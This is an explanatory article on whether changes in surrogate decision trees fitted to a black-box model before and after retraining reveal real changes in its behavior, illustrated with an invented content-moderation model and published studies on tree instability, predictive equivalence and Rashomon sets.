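# Can changes in surrogate explanations reveal real changes in a model's behavior?

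## Surrogate explanations and what a changed surrogate is taken to show

A surrogate explanation, or surrogate, is an interpretable prediction model that approximates a complex one (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Random Forests*). The complex model might be a neural network with millions of numerical weights, or a random forest, which combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. People learn very little from reading such a model line by line, so an auditor treats it as a black-box model, studying only its inputs and outputs, and trains a simpler, readable model to imitate it. A global surrogate has to reproduce the black-box model's outputs over the whole range of inputs, not only near a single case. It is often a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests with an output at the end of each branch.

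Developers regularly modify their models, sometimes as a safety intervention, such as retraining a model to refuse harmful requests or to treat two groups of applicants alike. To check the result, an auditor can fit one surrogate tree to the model before the intervention and another to the model after it, then compare them. The difference between the two trees is called a surrogate diff. If the trees look different, the auditor may conclude that the intervention changed the model, and even that it worked.

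An invented example can help test that conclusion. A social network runs a moderation model that labels each post "allow" or "block". Four readable features describe each post: its number of links, the account's age, the number of complaints from other users, and the number of words from a list of slurs. The company discovers that the model is letting scams through. Most are posts with more than two links from accounts less than a week old, and they do their damage before anyone complains. The company retrains the model to block them. On ordinary traffic, the retraining should change 2% of decisions, or 200 in every 10,000, from allow to block and leave the rest unchanged. An auditor with no access to the weights fits one tree to the old model and another to the new one.

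### Growing a tree on a model's outputs

The auditor collects a sample of posts, runs the model on each, and records the outputs. The auditor then trains a decision tree on the sample to predict the model's outputs rather than whether each post really was a scam. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning over explanations, does this in a few lines of code that train a neural network, collect its predicted labels, and train a tree of depth three on those labels instead of the true ones.

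The usual algorithm for growing the tree is CART (classification and regression trees), from the 1980s. It tries every threshold on every feature and keeps the test that splits the sample into the two most uniform groups. A common measure of uniformity is Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each output in the group. A group in which the model allows every post has impurity 0, and a group that is half allow and half block has impurity 0.5, the maximum for two outputs.

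Suppose the sample has ten posts, and the old model allows six and blocks four. The impurity is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. *ShapShift* (2026), a paper on explaining shifts in a model's predictions, expresses the same measure more intuitively, by counting the pairs of inputs in a group for which the model gives different outputs. Ten posts make 100 ordered pairs (counting each post with itself), and in 48 of them one post is allowed and the other blocked. To compare candidate tests, the algorithm computes the impurity of the two groups each test produces, weights each group's impurity by its share of the posts, and subtracts the total from 0.48.

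| Candidate test | Posts answering yes | Posts answering no | Weighted impurity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two complaints? | 1 allow, 4 block (0.32) | 5 allow, 0 block (0) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Account younger than 30 days? | 2 allow, 3 block (0.48) | 4 allow, 1 block (0.32) | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The test on complaints scores best and becomes the root of the tree. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. It is greedy, meaning that it takes the best test available at each point and never revises an earlier one, so everything below the root depends on the test chosen there.

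Without a limit, CART keeps splitting until every group is uniform or too small to divide, and the resulting tree can be as hard to read as the model it is meant to explain. The auditor therefore limits the tree's size. A tree of depth three has at most seven tests and eight end points, or leaves. Each leaf outputs the model's most common decision on the sample posts that reached it, so the tree may only approximate the model. If the tree above stopped after its first test, it would output "block" for all five posts with more than two complaints, although the model allowed one of them.

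Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model. The one-test tree matches the model on nine posts out of ten, but the tree was fitted to those posts, so this figure overstates its fidelity. A fair estimate uses held-out posts; if the tree and the model agree on 950 of 1,000 of them, fidelity is 95%. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) reports fidelity on both training and test data. Its models output numbers instead of classes, so it uses R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Fidelity differs from accuracy because it compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's, not with the correct answers, so a tree can have perfect fidelity to a moderation model that is wrong half the time.

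### From neural networks in the 1990s to current audits

The method is about thirty years old. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik wanted to keep the predictive accuracy of neural networks and still have something that people could inspect. Their algorithm, Trepan, uses the trained network as an oracle, submitting inputs and recording the class that the network assigns to each. In ordinary tree growing, every split divides the data, so the lowest tests are chosen using only a few examples. Trepan avoids this by generating more inputs wherever it runs short, and it considers at least 1,000 before choosing any split. Unlike the recipe above, it scores splits by gain ratio, a measure from information theory, and allows tests of the form "at least two of these three conditions hold".

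Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 tests and measured fidelity on held-out cases in four domains. The trees agreed with the networks on 95.9% of congressional voting records, 94.1% of heart-disease cases, 92.4% of candidate protein-coding regions in DNA and 85.7% of promoters, the stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins. That is good for a general picture of what a network has learned, but the trees still disagreed with the networks on 4% to 14% of cases, which is more than the 2% change the moderation company is looking for.

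In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) presented the algorithm as applicable to any learned model and tried it on ensembles of networks and on a network that controlled elevators. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) described an algorithm close to the recipe above. This algorithm estimates the distribution of the training data, draws new inputs from that estimate for each part of the tree, labels them with the black-box model, and splits by weighted Gini impurity until the tree reaches a fixed size.

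Bastani and his co-authors also made what amounts to an early surrogate diff. They extracted a tree from each of two random forests that predicted diabetes risk, one for each of two healthcare providers' patients, and compared the trees. The comparison led them to differences in how the providers recorded diagnoses. One provider recorded high cholesterol almost entirely under a single code (30% of patients, against 2% under a neighboring code), while the other used the two codes about equally (18% and 19%). A diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, present in 10% of the second provider's patients and 1% of the first's, never appeared in explanations of the first provider's model. The trees helped locate these differences, but the findings are convincing because the percentages come from direct counts of the patient records.

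Researchers still audit models by querying them and fitting surrogates that imitate their outputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model and an analyst each built surrogates of 32 clinical prediction models. The language model typically took 16 minutes per audit, and its surrogate was more faithful than the analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. At that speed, it is practical to fit a surrogate before and after every update.

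### What counts as a change in behavior

Judging whether a surrogate diff reveals a real change requires a definition of real change that does not refer to surrogates. The natural candidate is the disagreement rate, the probability that an old model f and a new model g give different outputs, f(x) ≠ g(x), on an input x drawn from a stated distribution P. Anyone who can run both models can estimate it by running them on the same sample from P and counting the mismatches. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, stresses that the count needs no labels, because it does not matter which output was right. He puts agreement between old and new models under realistic updates at 80% to 99.9% of traffic, so a disagreement rate of 2% is toward the low end of what a routine update produces.

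Accuracy is a poor substitute for the disagreement rate, which Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) call "predictive churn" in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*. They give the example of one classifier with 90% accuracy and a successor with 91%. The two disagree on 1% of inputs if the successor only corrects some of the old mistakes, but on 19% if they make their mistakes on entirely different inputs. They can't disagree on more than 19%, because disagreement never exceeds the sum of the two error rates, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows. The overall share of blocked posts is also a poor substitute. If a retrained moderation model newly blocks 2% of posts and newly allows another 2%, it blocks as many as before, but 4% of its decisions have changed.

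The input distribution is part of the definition because the disagreement rate depends on it. The retraining in the example should produce a disagreement rate of 2% on ordinary traffic. The same retraining might produce a rate near 100% on a test set that consists only of posts with many links from week-old accounts, and a rate of zero on posts without links. All three figures would be correct, but none gives information about inputs outside its distribution, such as a phrase that no user has yet typed.

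This definition excludes several things that look like change, such as a change in the weights alone. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer of a neural network, together with all their connections, the weight file changes but the model's output for every post stays the same. The disagreement rate is therefore zero under any distribution.

Another is a change in how the explanation is written. Take the rule "block a post if it has more than two links and the account is less than a week old". One tree can test links first, and another can test account age first. The trees give the same output for every post, even though they seem to describe models with different priorities. Their difference is structural, meaning that it lies in the features, thresholds or order of the tests. A functional difference is a difference in outputs, and only functional differences count toward the disagreement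 rate.

Run-to-run noise is harder to deal with because it does show up in the outputs. A large language model processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can alter the arithmetic enough to change a close decision. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found that re-batching changed 0.71% and 0.95% of decisions in two unchanged models. If the moderation model behaves similarly, part of any measured 2% disagreement would also have appeared between two runs of the old model.

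### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the reasoning from a changed tree to a successful intervention can be set out in full:

1. The surrogate tracks the model.
2. An unchanged model would have produced the same surrogate.
3. So a different surrogate means a different model.
4. The difference is the one that the developers intended.

An auditor who relies on a false premise can raise a false alarm, miss a real change, or attribute a real change to the wrong cause.

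A surrogate that does not track the model closely will typically miss a change. Suppose one leaf of the old tree contains the posts with few complaints and more than two links. These posts make up 10% of traffic, and the old model allows nearly all of them. After retraining, the model blocks the fifth of them that come from accounts less than a week old, which accounts for the entire intended change of 2% of traffic. The model still allows most posts in the leaf, so the leaf still outputs "allow". If the depth limit leaves no room for a further test, the second tree can be identical to the first, so the surrogate diff is empty even though the intervention worked as intended.

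Researchers disagree about how much tracking the argument needs. Bastani and his co-authors held that a tree which approximates the model well also mirrors its computation. Mairhöfer and colleagues disagree, warning that similar predictions do not imply similar decision structures. They compared twelve methods for interpreting random forests on simulated and real data, and the methods that best reproduced a forest's predictions were often not the ones that best reproduced its use of variables. Their view is safer because the tree-growing algorithm receives only outputs from the model. If new accounts also tend to post more links, a test on account age and a test on links will sort the posts in nearly the same way, so the tree may contain one while the model relies on the other. Even at high fidelity, then, a new "account age" test in the second tree is weak evidence that the model has started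 using account age.

False alarms come from the second premise. The two trees are usually fitted to different samples of posts, and a different sample can produce a different split even when the model is the same. Bastani and colleagues proved that their extracted tree converges to the tree that unlimited data would give as the number of sampled inputs grows, provided that no two candidate splits tie exactly. In practice, their repeated extractions from a single forest still matched on only some of their nodes. An auditor who sees two different trees and has never refitted the first cannot tell which differences would have appeared even if the model had not changed.

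The auditor can remove that particular problem by using the same posts and the same random seed for both trees. An unchanged model with repeatable outputs then yields an identical tree, so the third premise holds and a different tree must come from a different model. However, a different tree does not show how much the model changed. Suppose two candidate tests for the root of the tree are almost equally good. If the model's decision on a single post changes from allow to block, the order of the two tests can reverse, and because the algorithm is greedy, everything below the root may then change as well. The trees can then look completely different when the models differ on only one post in several thousand. Reporting that as a change in the model's policy would be a false alarm, even though the model did change. Identical trees also do not establish that the models are identical, as in the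 earlier case of the leaf that went on allowing posts.

If the fourth premise is false, the surrogate can be entirely correct and the change still be attributed to the wrong cause. Retraining changes models in ways that nobody chose. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of classifiers on random resamples of the same chemistry data, with no intervention. Across nine data sets, the accuracy of the two classifiers in a pair differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. The data sets had only about 300 to 4,700 training molecules, and a moderation model trained on millions of examples may well vary less. Still, disagreement on that scale would obscure an intended change of 2%, and a surrogate diff would pick up real differences in behavior that were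 mostly due to random sampling.

An intervention can also have effects its developers didn't intend. Usama and Qadir trained a language model to follow a new filing rule under which science and technology news goes under business. The changed decisions within news classification, the rule's declared scope, made up 2.1% of all traffic, almost exactly the size of the change in the moderation example. But the update also altered 21.8% of the decisions outside that scope, so about nine in ten of the changed decisions had nothing to do with sorting news. This happened because "business" was always option C in the multiple-choice training data, and the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the change outside the scope fell to 7.9%.

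The moderation model could fail in a similar way. If nearly all the scams in the retraining data came from new accounts, the model might learn to block new accounts whether or not they post links. Account age would then move toward the top of the surrogate tree, as the developers hoped, but the model would also block ordinary newcomers' first posts.

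## Refitting a surrogate to an unchanged model

The second premise of the argument is that an unchanged model would have produced the same surrogate. An auditor can test this without any intervention by fitting a tree to a model, then using the same procedure to fit another tree on a fresh sample of inputs. Because the model hasn't changed, any difference between the two trees comes from the fitting. Researchers who ran this test on small benchmark models found that the ordinary procedure rarely produces the same tree twice.

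### How a near-tie rearranges a tree

Suppose that, before its retraining, the moderation model blocks 60% of posts with more than two complaints and 10% of the rest, and that a quarter of all posts have more than two complaints. Suppose also that the figures for posts with more than two links are almost identical. The two tests then separate allowed posts from blocked ones about equally well. Each has a Gini gain, the reduction in impurity it achieves, of about 0.094. Over all traffic, the complaints test's gain is 0.001 higher.

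The auditor sees only a sample of that traffic. A few extra allowed posts with many links in the sample would make the links test look worse than it is, and a few extra allowed posts with many complaints would do the same to the complaints test. When the complaints test leads by only 0.001, chance can easily put the links test ahead and make it the root. The algorithm then looks for the best way to split the posts with many links and the posts with few, instead of the posts with many complaints and the posts with few. Because these groups contain different posts, the best tests and thresholds within them can also differ, all the way down to the leaves.

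In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) trained a random forest to predict whether a breast mass was malignant. They then fitted depth-three trees to the unchanged forest 100 times, each time on 1,000 newly generated cases. The most common tree, which appeared 44 times, tested first whether the mass had an irregular shape and then whether it had a well-defined margin. At least 27 of the other trees tested the margin first. A doctor reading one of those would get a different idea of what the forest relies on most, even though some of them sort patients into exactly the same groups as the most common tree.

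Their other data set, which describes cell nuclei in breast tissue, gave less stable results. No tree appeared more than 11 times in 100. The candidates for the top split included the radius, the perimeter and the area of the largest nuclei. All three measure size, so splitting on any of them divides the data in nearly the same way. Correlated features are common in practice, and they make near-ties between splits likely.

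Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, describe the general cause, which is that many different trees predict about equally well, so a slight change in the data can change which one is chosen. They studied trees trained directly on patient records. In their example, a hospital retrains a physician's decision-support tree as more patients arrive, and the new tree looks notably different from the one the physician had learned to use.

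### How many queries make a split repeatable

Unlike someone working with a fixed set of patient records, an auditor can have the model label as many new inputs as the budget allows. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) worked out how many labeled inputs are enough to make a split repeatable.

Let Δ be the gap in Gini gain between the best test and a rival, measured on a sample of n queries. Gini gains are computed from averages over the sample, so when n is large the measured gap is approximately normally distributed around the true gap with variance σ²/n, where σ describes how much individual queries vary in their effect on the gap. A gap measured on a second, independent sample of the same size has the same variance, so the difference between the two measurements has variance 2σ²/n. An auditor who has measured a gap of Δ should therefore expect the next measurement to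 fall around Δ with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

The two tests change places if the next measurement falls below zero. To keep the probability of that at or below α, the auditor needs

Δ ≥ zσ√(2/n), or equivalently n ≥ 2σ²z²/Δ²,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α.

In the moderation example, σ works out at about 0.3. Suppose the auditor measures a gap of 0.001 and will accept a 10% chance of reversal, so that z is 1.2816. The requirement is then

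n ≥ 2 × 0.3² × 1.2816² / 0.001² ≈ 296,000 queries

for a single split. With 10,000 queries, the same formula puts the chance of reversal at 41%, so the choice of root is not much better than a coin toss. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap. A gap of 0.01 needs only about 3,000 queries, but a gap of 0.0005 needs nearly 1.2 million.

The auditor does not know the gap in advance, so Zhou, Zhou and Hooker's method starts each split with a modest sample, estimates the chance of reversal, and adds queries until that chance is low enough. The leading test usually has many rivals, so the method adds up the chances of losing to each one. This sum is an upper limit on the chance of losing to any of them, which makes the method cautious. Two exactly tied tests would keep it running forever, so it also caps the number of queries and, at the cap, picks whichever test is ahead.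 With a cap of 500,000 queries and σ at 0.3, it cannot reliably separate tests whose gains differ by less than about 0.0008.

This control applies to one split at a time, but the risks accumulate over a tree. A full tree of depth three has seven splits. If each has a 90% chance of being repeated, independently of the others, the whole tree has a 48% chance. For the whole tree to repeat 95% of the time, an auditor must keep each split's chance of reversal to about 0.7%, which takes about 1.1 million queries for a split with a gap of 0.001.

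Zhou, Xu and Hooker applied the same sample-size formula to whole trees. Their method generates many candidate trees, measures how closely each one matches the model, and adds data until the best candidate would probably be chosen again. With up to 100,000 generated cases, the most common tree appeared 100 times out of 100 on the mammography data, up from 44, and 94 times on the cell-nuclei data, up from 11. They used a fairly lenient standard, counting two trees as the same if they tested the same features in the same positions, even if the thresholds differed. They also limited the trees to depth three. Their theoretical analysis indicates that this limit matters because deeper trees have many more possible structures and the closest candidates are harder to tell apart.

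The problem also affects surrogates that are ordered lists of if-then rules. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker fitted such lists to the mammography forest, the most common list appeared in only 21 of 100 fits. With the larger samples, one list appeared in 94 of 100.

### One hundred refits of the same forest

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker compared their stabilized method of fitting surrogate trees with an ordinary one on eight data sets. For each data set, they trained one random forest of 200 trees, kept it fixed, and fitted 100 surrogate trees to it with each method. The ordinary method grew the whole tree from one sample of the forest's predictions, nine times the size of the training data. For the depression data, which come from an 88-item screening questionnaire, this meant 4,500 queries. The stabilized method could use up to 500,000 queries for each split, with α set at 0.1. All the surrogates had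 six layers, and two counted as identical only if every feature and threshold matched. Exact matches were possible because both methods chose from the same limited list of thresholds.

The last column of the table below converts their counts into the chance that two refits differ. On the depression data, for example, 100 refits make 4,950 pairs. The most common tree appeared 86 times, which gives 3,655 identical pairs, and the rarer trees add fewer than 20 more. About 74% of pairs therefore match and 26% differ. The published counts cover only the three most common trees, so the column gives a range where they are not enough to calculate an exact figure.

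| Data set | Distinct trees in 100 refits, ordinary recipe | Distinct trees in 100 refits, stabilized recipe | Copies of the most common stabilized tree | Chance that two stabilized refits differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-model failures | 100 | 4 | 86 | 25% |
| Depression | 100 | 6 | 86 | 26% |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 | 50% |
| Cardiotocography | 100 | 9 | 68 | 52% |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 | 83% |
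| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 | 83–86% |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 | 90–93% |
| Car | 70 | 41 | 13 | 94–96% |

On five of the eight data sets, the ordinary method never produced the same tree twice. The stabilized method reproduced trees far more often, but two of its refits to the same red-wine forest still differed about nine times in ten. Having few features did not help much. The car data have only six, and their stabilized trees were the least repeatable.

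These percentages are the false-alarm rates of an auditor who reports a change whenever two trees differ. The higher the rate, the weaker the evidence a different tree provides. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the model changed, and that a real change always produces a different tree. With a false-alarm rate of 26%, a different tree raises the probability of a real change from 50% to 79%. With the red-wine rate, the probability rises only to about 52%. Under the ordinary recipe on the depression data, every refit produces a different tree, so the probability stays at 50%.

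Exact matching is strict, counting even a slightly moved threshold near the bottom of a tree as a difference. An auditor would probably ignore that but not a new root, so seriously misleading differences are less common than the mismatches counted in the table. Trees with six layers also have more places to differ, since they allow up to 31 tests, compared with seven in a tree of depth three. But Zhou, Xu and Hooker used depth-three trees and ignored thresholds, and their unstabilized trees still varied widely.

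Refitting also produced different trees on simulated data. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker generated data with five features from a rule that was itself almost a tree, trained one forest on the data, and fitted five-layer surrogates to that forest. The 100 refits produced several tree structures with caps of 10,000 and 100,000 queries per split, and all produced the same tree only when the cap reached one million.

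The counts in the table come from the 2018 preprint. The 2024 journal version, also called *Approximation trees*, describes the experiment with the same eight data sets, number of refits, query cap and α, and draws the same general conclusion that common tree methods fail to reproduce a single stable explanation of one model. It adds a test on a neural network with one hidden layer of five units, trained on breast-cancer data. Raising the cap from 5,000 to 50,000 queries per split made the surrogates more repeatable, as it had with forests. The ordinary recipe was slightly more stable for the network than for the forest, which the authors attribute to the network's outputs being close to 0 or 1 on an easy task. So the instability is not limited to random forests, although a network that small is weak evidence of how bad it would be for a modern moderation model.

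A high fidelity score does not show that a tree is repeatable. In the journal version, changing the query cap left the surrogates' fidelity unchanged and affected only how repeatable the trees were. The instability arises when two nearly tied tests imitate the model almost equally well, so a tree built on either one has about the same fidelity. If an auditor reports 95% fidelity for both the old tree and the new one, those scores therefore don't show whether refitting would reproduce either tree.

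Surrogates with near-perfect fidelity can still explain the same model differently. *AtomEx* (2026) builds surrogates for an image classifier by grouping pixels into parts, such as the roof of a school bus. Three surrogates of one classifier, fitted with different random seeds, had fidelity of 98.8% to 99.5% for beagles and 97.2% to 99.8% for school buses. The researchers then matched the groups from two seeds as well as they could. Of the pixels that were relevant in both surrogates, 73% fell into matching groups for beagles and 87% for school buses, compared with 29% and 35% when they paired each image with a different one. More than a quarter of the shared beagle pixels therefore changed groups with the seed.

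### What the convergence theorems promise

Enough queries might make a surrogate tree fully repeatable. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, prove that the split found by the algorithm converges to the best possible split as the sample grows. This holds if there is a single best split, the auditor samples inputs uniformly at random over their whole range, and the algorithm searches greedily, as CART does.

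They also estimate how quickly the fitted threshold approaches the best one as the number of queries, n, grows. If a feature ranges from a to b, the two thresholds should be within 3(b − a)/(2(n − 1)) of each other about 95% of the time. For account ages from 0 to 3,000 days and about 10,000 queries, this margin is less than half a day. In a simulation with a single sharp step in the output, the intervals contained the true threshold about 95% of the time once the sample size reached 500.

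That rate is probably too optimistic for most models. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, use a much slower rate, with the error shrinking only with the cube root of the sample size. The slower rate applies when the average output changes gradually along the feature, and the faster one when the output jumps at the threshold, as in Lu and Lee's simulation. Lu and Lee state their rate more generally, but their proof assumes that the fitted threshold approaches the best one as fast as the nearest sampled value does, which is not guaranteed when the output changes gradually. A moderation model that weighs account age against other features will usually have a block rate that falls gradually with age. Making a threshold ten times more precise for such a model takes about 1,000 times as many queries, instead of the ten times as many needed at the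 faster rate.

The theorems also concern the threshold on one feature at a time. They do not establish how quickly the algorithm settles on one feature over another, such as complaints over links, the choice that rearranged the moderation tree. Lu and Lee handle this choice by simulation because errors accumulate down the tree. At each split, they draw a fresh sample 100 times, record which feature and threshold the algorithm selects, and keep the most frequent selection. On a simulated function of two features, the algorithm selected the same feature every time at eight of the nine main splits and 97% of the time at the ninth. That is impressive, but two features leave little room for near-ties. Lu and Lee consider samples of 60,000 sufficient for fewer than about 20 continuous features and expect to need more efficient sampling beyond that.

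The condition that there is a single best split matters most for a surrogate diff. When several splits tie exactly, the algorithm can keep alternating among them however large the sample becomes, which Lu and Lee call split oscillation. In their earlier preprint, *Distillation Decision Tree* (2022), they acknowledge that some models have a set of equally good splits, which may fill an interval of thresholds. In the 2025 paper, they argue that exact ties are rare with real data and do no harm, since either split is a reasonable choice. That is fair for a tree used to predict, but an auditor comparing two trees may mistake the alternation for a change in the model. A near-tie satisfies the condition but behaves like an exact tie until the sample is very large.

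Uniform sampling also has a drawback. It gives as much weight to a post with 200 links from a ten-year-old account as to an ordinary message, so the tree may end up describing how the model treats posts that hardly anyone writes. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a study of surrogates that imitate a model near a single case, similarly points out that the same surrogate can receive different fidelity scores under different input distributions. Even a perfectly repeatable tree is useful for judging a change on ordinary traffic only if the auditor sampled from similar traffic.

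### Why a fixed sample and seed are not enough

An auditor can avoid making all these queries by fitting both trees to the same posts with the same random seed. This is good practice and removes the false alarms in the table above, but a small change in the model can still produce a very different tree.

The moderation example shows how large the disproportion can be. Suppose the auditor fits both trees to the same 10,000 posts, and the complaints test leads the links test by 0.001 on the old model's outputs. A minor update then makes the model block one post it used to allow, which has many links and few complaints. The new decision makes the post's group under the complaints test less uniform, because the model blocks only 10% of that group, and makes its group under the links test more uniform, because the model blocks 60% of that one. Together, these effects reduce the complaints test's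 lead by about 0.0002, so five such posts would bring the two tests level and a sixth would put the links test ahead.

A change to 0.06% of decisions can therefore replace the root and rearrange everything below it. The intended retraining changes 2% of decisions and would also move links to the top, because the scams it targets have many links and few complaints. The auditor could see much the same surrogate diff in both cases. More data would not help, because the gap of 0.001 comes from the old model, not the sample. With 296,000 posts, changing about 150 decisions, or 0.05%, would still cause the reversal.

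The method also depends on repeatable outputs. At the rates that Usama and Qadir measured, re-batching alone would change 71 to 95 decisions in a sample of 10,000 posts. Many of these changes would not affect the choice of root, and some would cancel out, but six on the wrong posts are enough to change the root. So if the moderator is a language model, an auditor who fixes the sample and the seed could still see a new tree when the model has not changed.

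A tree fitted to a fixed sample also depends on which sample the auditor chose. The journal version of *Approximation trees* considers removing the variability by always using the training data as the sample, but argues that the training data are themselves a source of uncertainty. In two simulated settings, 1,000 training points were resampled 100 times. Ordinary trees fitted to those points varied more in structure and matched the model less well than stabilized trees fitted to new inputs generated around the points. Two auditors who each fix a different sample could therefore reach different conclusions about the same update, even though each would get the same answer every time they repeated their own analysis.

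Varying the seed gives the auditor more information than fixing it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this for SHAP, a method that divides credit for a single prediction among the input features. It uses one seed for training the model and another for the explanation method's random sampling. Changing only the explanation seed shows how much the explanations vary for a fixed model, and changing only the training seed shows how much they vary because of retraining. An auditor of the moderation model could refit the old model's tree many times and check whether the new model's trees differ from these by more than these differ from each other. A permutation test can make this comparison formal.

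For that purpose, a graded measure of distance is more useful than a count of identical trees. Bertsimas and Digalakis represent a tree as a collection of root-to-leaf paths, each defined by the feature ranges it allows and the output at its end. They find the best matching between the paths of two trees and add up the differences. Reordering the same tests adds nothing to this distance, and moving a threshold slightly adds little. They also used the measure to select more stable trees, and across six medical data sets they gained 38% in stability on average for a 4.6% loss in predictive power. A near-tie that brings in different tests lower down would still produce a large distance, so the auditor would need to compare it with the spread from the old model's refits.

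Refitting the surrogate to the old model does not measure the variation that comes from training. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker controlled the randomness in the queries but did not examine whether a forest trained on a different sample of the same data would lead to a different tree. If the intervention involves retraining, the auditor also needs copies of the model retrained without the intervention, since ordinary retraining might change the tree just as much.

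## Different surrogates that fit equally well

Surrogate trees refit to an unchanged model differ mainly because many trees imitate it about equally well. Researchers call this multiplicity, and it can mislead an auditor in three ways. Two trees may look different but give the same output for every post. They may give different outputs for some posts but match the model equally often. Or the old and new models may really differ, but only because retraining a model rarely reproduces it exactly.

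### One rule, two trees

The links-first and age-first trees described earlier give the same output for every post. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call such trees predictively equivalent and use the rule "x1 and x2" as their example. With "more than two links" as x1 and "account less than a week old" as x2, each tree has three paths:

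| Tree that tests links first | Tree that tests account age first |
|---|---|
| Few links: allow | Old account: allow |
| Many links, old account: allow | New account, few links: allow |
| Many links, new account: block | New account, many links: block |

The order of the tests also affects how important each feature appears. A common score, Gini importance, measures how much a feature's tests reduce impurity. Suppose that half of all posts have many links, half come from new accounts, and the two are independent. The model then blocks a quarter of posts, so the impurity at the root is 0.375. Whichever test comes first reduces it by 0.125, and the other reduces it by 0.25. The tree that tests links first therefore makes account age look twice as important as links, and the other tree does the opposite. If an auditor fitted the links-first tree before an update and the age-first tree after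 it, they could wrongly conclude from the roots that the model had come to rely more on account age, or from the importance scores that it had come to rely more on links.

With more features, the scores become even less reliable. McTavish and colleagues fitted three trees, with different random seeds, to data from a rule that required ten conditions to hold at once. The trees were equivalent, but each feature's importance score varied widely among them. Some features that the rule used scored almost as low as two irrelevant ones.

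To detect equivalent trees, McTavish and colleagues convert each tree into a logical formula that leaves out the order of its tests. They join the paths that lead to each output with "or", then shorten the result with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. In the links-first tree, the paths to "allow" give "few links, or many links and an old account". The condition "many links" is unnecessary because the model allows posts with few links anyway, so the formula shortens to "few links or an old account". The age-first tree gives "an old account, or a new account and few links", which shortens to the same formula. McTavish and colleagues prove that two trees are predictively equivalent exactly when their shortened formulas match.

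That proof holds only if the software always picks the same formula when a rule has more than one shortest formula. If its choice varies between runs, two equivalent trees can get different formulas, and the auditor will see a functional difference that does not exist. The opposite error cannot happen, since trees that really differ never share a formula. McTavish and colleagues require the software to make the same choice every time, and they tested that it does. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), who examine this condition in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that nobody has formally proved that it always will.

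Speed is a more practical limitation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev designed trees whose formulas are especially hard to shorten. A tree with 33 nodes (tests and leaves together) took 40 seconds, and one with 39 took 46 minutes. They gave up on a tree with 45 nodes after more than 41 hours. A surrogate of depth three has at most 15 nodes, so the formula method should handle it easily. The six-layer trees in the refitting experiments could have up to 63, which may be too many.

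Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also give a faster test that needs no formulas. It pairs each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different output, and checks whether any input could follow both. The table above has four such pairs, and each contains a contradiction, such as a post with both few links and many links, so the trees are equivalent. On two trees with about 1,200 nodes each, the test took 3.7 seconds. It is also more informative when the trees are not equivalent, because a pair of paths without a contradiction describes a kind of post on which the trees disagree. The auditor can then find out how common such posts are and run both models on them.

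### Every tree that imitates the model well enough

Many trees that fit a model well are not equivalent. The set of models whose performance is close to the best is called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, credits the statistician Leo Breiman with bringing the term into the field in 2001.

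For surrogates, "performance" means agreement with the black-box model. Each tree t gets a score, called its objective, on a sample of posts:

Objective(t) = share of posts on which t and the model differ + λ × number of leaves in t

The first term is one minus the tree's fidelity on the sample. The second penalizes large trees by adding λ for each leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose objective is at most ε above the lowest, where the auditor chooses the tolerance ε.

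Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has six leaves and 95% fidelity, giving it an objective of 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. With ε at 0.02, the set includes every tree that scores 0.13 or less. A six-leaf tree with 93% fidelity qualifies, as does a four-leaf tree with 91%. Two such trees can disagree with each other on more posts than either disagrees with the model, because they may misclassify different posts.

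An auditor could not find this set by scoring every possible tree, because even ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm called TreeFARMS that rules out most of them in large groups. It first finds the best tree with an existing exact method and uses it to calculate the threshold for the set. It then builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it adds the errors in the finished leaves to the penalty for all the leaves so far, and counts no errors for the rest of the tree. If the total is above the threshold, nothing added later can bring it down, so the algorithm discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

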